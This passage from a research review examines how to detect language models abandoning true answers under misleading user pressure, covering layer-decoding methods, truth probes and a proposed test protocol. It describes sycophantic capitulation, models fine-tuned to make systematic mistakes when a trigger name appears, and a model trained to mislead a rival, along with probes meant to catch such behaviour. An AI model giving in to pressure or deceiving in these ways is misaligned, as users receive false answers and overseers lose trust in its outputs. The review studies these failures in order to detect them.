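Jiang and colleagues' classifier, which was up to 88% accurate, may have had an easier test. They shuffled their trajectories and set aside a random fifth for testing, so the training and test sets probably contained the same kinds of fact, and perhaps the same facts in different words. A shortage of labelled data may be less of a problem, since *CHAIR* (2025) reports that about fifteen labelled questions are enough to fit a classifier on six statistics of the layerwise logits. *TriLens* (2026) uses more of the network, measuring the uncertainty of the logit lens's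 prediction for each layer's attention and MLP outputs as well as for the running total.

Some errors may defeat all of these methods. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes wrong answers that draw on real associations with the subject from those that don't. A model that gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace is using a strong association between the two, while one that gives Portland for somebody it has no information about is guessing. To sort the errors, the researchers blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output changed. In Llama-3-8B, existing detectors distinguished guesses from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but only 0.48 to 0.69 for errors based on associations.

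These errors resemble correct answers partly because of how they were sorted: an error counted as associated only if it depended on the subject more than the average correct answer did. The detectors' poor results are still a concern. People often make plausible mistakes of this kind too, and if a user suggests Chicago, the model's agreement may look much like recalling a fact.

### Taking the answer from an earlier layer

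If later layers sometimes override the true answer, using the earlier layers' predictions as well might improve the model's answers without the need to detect overrides. The main methods differ in whether they raise or lower an answer's score when earlier layers favour it.

*DoLa* (2023) counts it against. The method subtracts an earlier layer's log-probabilities from the final ones and considers only words that the last layer finds reasonably likely. For two such words, the new margin is

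$$m_{\text{DoLa}} = m_L - m_\ell$$

where $m_L$ is the final margin and $m_\ell$ the earlier one. The method therefore rewards whichever answer gained ground after layer $\ell$, which suits late correction. It can't rescue an overtaken answer from a layer where that answer led, because subtracting a positive number from a negative one makes it more negative. In pressured A, subtracting layer 5 changes the margin from −1.5 to −2.6.

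The gains from this method are uneven. *DoLa* reports improvements of 2 to 4% on FACTOR, a test that uses long passages. The best layers to subtract were in the lower part of the network for FACTOR and in the upper part for TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, Gao measured a relative improvement of 25.4% for Qwen2.5-7B but 1.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. The automatic rule for choosing a layer nearly always picked layer 0 or 1, so these gains provide little evidence about cases where one answer overtakes another in the middle layers. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) uses attention patterns to choose the layer and does at least as well as DoLa.

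*Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) describes SLED as a weighted average of every layer's predictions, so an answer's lead in early layers counts in its favour. In one example, which resembles an overridden answer, six toys cost 10 tokens each, with 10% off for buying four or more. After "6 x 10", the model is about to write "=" and leave out the discount, although many middle layers favoured another "x", which leads to "6 x 10 x 0.9". Rashtchian and Juan report accuracy gains of up to 16%, and decoding takes about 4% longer than with DoLa.

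Averaging can also restore a wrong guess. In another of their examples, SLED correctly favours Victoria over Vancouver as the capital of British Columbia. But Hu and colleagues found that on similar questions, the middle layers of OLMo-2 13B favoured the larger city, so giving those layers more weight would make that model's answers worse.

In *TRACE*, Ranade (2026) argues that no fixed rule can work everywhere, because middle layers are more truthful than the last layer on some questions and less truthful on others. TRACE follows each candidate answer's trajectory through the layers. It then keeps the final answer, adds or subtracts a summary of several layers, or takes the answer from one earlier layer, depending on the trajectory and the model's weights. Ranade tested it on 15 models and three benchmarks with the same settings. The share of questions on which the true answer scored highest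 rose in all 45 combinations of model and benchmark, by 12.3 percentage points on average.

The claim that no layer is always more truthful fits the evidence for both overtaken answers and late corrections. The gains are harder to interpret because, for six of the models, including Llama-3.3-70B, one of the rules takes the answer from layer 0, before any attention head has run. A score at layer 0 can depend only on the words of the answer and the last token of the prompt. If that score picks out true answers, it must be because the benchmark's true and false answers are worded differently.

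Two of the paper's examples add to this doubt. In one, the true answer leads from layer 0 to layer 39 of Qwen3-14B and loses only at the end, but a lead at layer 0 can't come from understanding the question. In the other, the question is whether a gin and tonic and a Paloma are both based on tequila, and the answer marked as true is "yes", although a gin and tonic is made with gin. TRACE also needs a list of candidate answers and took on average 2.27 times as long as ordinary decoding.

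### Probes in the middle layers

A probe can be trained to detect the truth directly, without tracking competing answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether such a probe still works when the model answers falsely. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 tasks to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes if it contained "Bob". In the addition task, the mistake was to call a sum correct if its first digit was one too high. The researchers trained probes on the "Alice" prompts and applied them to the "Bob" prompts.

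Probes in the middle layers mostly still gave the right answer, while those in later layers sometimes switched to the answer the model was about to give. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. It recovered 75% when the researchers trained it only on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones. To choose a layer without using Bob's prompts, they took the earliest layer whose score on Alice's prompts was at least 95% of the way from chance to the best layer's score.

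Mallen and colleagues also combined the probes' scores from all layers into an outlier detector. They fitted it to Alice's easy questions, and it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. The detector may partly have been detecting the name, because it still scored between 0.69 and 0.90 on three tasks where the models behaved almost the same for Alice and Bob. A mistaken user's remark might also affect the hidden states differently from a name that the model has learned to treat as a trigger.

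*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates the problem that probably affected the frozen probes in the studies of medical hints and of pressure from several agents. In a simple game, the model should tell an ally the value of a secret bit (0 or 1) and tell a rival the opposite. The true value and the prescribed answer are always the same on the ally's prompts and opposite on the rival's, so a probe trained only on the ally's prompts could be tracking either. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B until it misled the rival every time. The probe trained on the ally's prompts then reached an AUROC of 1.000 at earlier layers, but at the last layer it scored 0.006, which is almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000 at the last layer too.

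Training on both kinds of prompt avoids the ambiguity but requires labelled examples of the model answering falsely, which someone monitoring a new model may not have.

The prompt in the main experiments states the secret bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of it. When Jayabahu made the model work out the bit by comparing two numbers, a probe on Gemma-2-9B stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers. This is better evidence that the probe reads something the model computed. But in the model trained to mislead, pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction made at most two of 1,000 answers truthful, so there is little sign that the model uses what the probe reads.

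Other recent work gives mixed support for probing the middle layers. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) finds that probes for true and false statements are most accurate in these layers. But *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) finds that a model's representation of a statement can flip from factual to non-factual during a conversation, generally consistently across many layers. The flip mainly affects statements about the topic under discussion, so a probe that works on single questions might fail in a long exchange with a mistaken user.

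Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, trained probes to detect when a model switches from a correct to an incorrect answer under pressure. The direction they found overlapped little with "truthful" directions from earlier work. Steering along it worked best in a few middle-layer attention heads that attended to the user's expressions of doubt. A probe trained to detect these switches might therefore catch cases that a probe for truth would miss.

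### A test protocol

None of these studies tests a detector on individual prompts where misleading content caused later layers to override a true answer. A fair test could work as follows.

1. Write each question in a neutral version, a pressured version and a control version with an irrelevant remark of similar length. Include questions that the model gets wrong on the neutral version, because a detector in use will meet those too.
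2. Put the right answer at each letter in turn, and read the scores of the answers' words as well as their letters.
3. Train a tuned lens on general text, with no pressured prompts in it, and run the logit lens alongside it.
4. Use a separate set of questions to choose the layers and the size of lead that will count, with the accumulation model's chance baseline as a guide. Fix both before the main test.
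5. Hide the right answers from the detector, and use them only to mark its flags.
6. Test on topics that played no part in the earlier steps, and preferably on a new form of pressure. Include models of several sizes, since Pandey found no late fall in the one 70-billion-parameter model measured.
7. At the same false-alarm rate, compare the detector with one that uses only the last layer's margin between the top two answers. Also compare it with simply asking the question neutrally and seeing whether the answer changes.
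8. For each flagged prompt, copy the middle-layer state into a neutral context and see whether the model gives the early favourite. Then rerun the pressured prompt while blocking the late attention heads from reading the misleading content, and see whether the early favourite wins. Count a case as an override only if the early favourite was true and passed both checks.

Asking the question neutrally will be a hard baseline to beat, because it needs no access to the model's internals and can reveal pre-empted answers as well as overtaken ones. A fair comparison needs a neutral wording that was not used to select the questions. Otherwise, the baseline could identify every changed answer by construction.

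A trajectory detector could be more useful where no neutral version exists. A long document may contain both a false sentence and facts needed for the answer, and nobody may know which sentence to remove. Similarly, removing few-shot examples with false labels may also remove the only description of the task.

### How many flags would be right

Even a fairly accurate detector will be wrong most of the time if overrides are rare. Suppose that 5% of a model's answers are true overrides, and that a detector catches 80% of them and raises a false alarm on 10% of other answers. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are overrides and the detector flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the other 950. The share of flags that are right is

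$$\frac{40}{40+95}\approx 30\%$$

Reducing false alarms to 1% would raise this share to about 81%. Catching every override but leaving false alarms at 10% would raise it only to about 34%. When overrides are rare, a low false-alarm rate matters much more than high sensitivity.

Detection gets worse on new kinds of prompt. At a 5% false-alarm rate, Sim and Park's full detector caught 75% of unsafe prompts when the test resembled the training data, but only 29% on the three difficult benchmarks left out of training. If a detector of overrides performed the same way, and 5% of answers were overrides, about 44% of the answers it flagged would be overrides on prompts like its training data, and about 23% on new kinds of prompt.

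Automatically replacing each flagged answer with the early favourite would therefore be unwise. In the first example, this would restore 40 true answers but change 95 others, including any that later layers had rightly corrected. A flag is better used as a reason to ask the question again without the user's remark or to check the answer against an outside source.

### Access and written reasoning

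Computing a trajectory requires the hidden state after each layer, the model's final rescaling and its unembedding matrix. Anyone can obtain these for a model with public weights, but only the developer or someone with special access can obtain them for a closed model. The causal checks also require changing hidden states or blocking attention heads while the model runs. A customer who receives only text can still ask the question neutrally.

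Reading the margins takes little compute when a question has fixed options, because the detector needs only a few tokens' scores at each layer. Open questions are harder because they have no list of candidate answers. The detector would have to compare the highest-ranked tokens, and many of those won't identify an answer.

If a model reasons in writing first, reading the layers at the final answer may be too late, because the answer often already appears in the text and the model may only need to copy it. The model's favoured answer may have changed several sentences earlier, as in the tsunami example from Duszenko and colleagues. A detector would therefore have to check many points in the text, and each check could raise a false alarm. With 50 sentences and an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each, about 39% of responses without an override would trigger at least one.

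*MTRE* (2025) adds up evidence over roughly the first ten tokens of a reply, instead of judging each token separately, and uses a version of Wald's sequential test to decide whether the reply is reliable. The method was designed for models that answer questions about images. A similar rule could add up evidence across sentences of reasoning and raise an alarm only when the total is high enough.

Written reasoning also complicates the neutral comparison, because the same prompt can produce different reasoning and a different answer on each run. The experimenter would need to run both versions several times and compare how often each answer appears.
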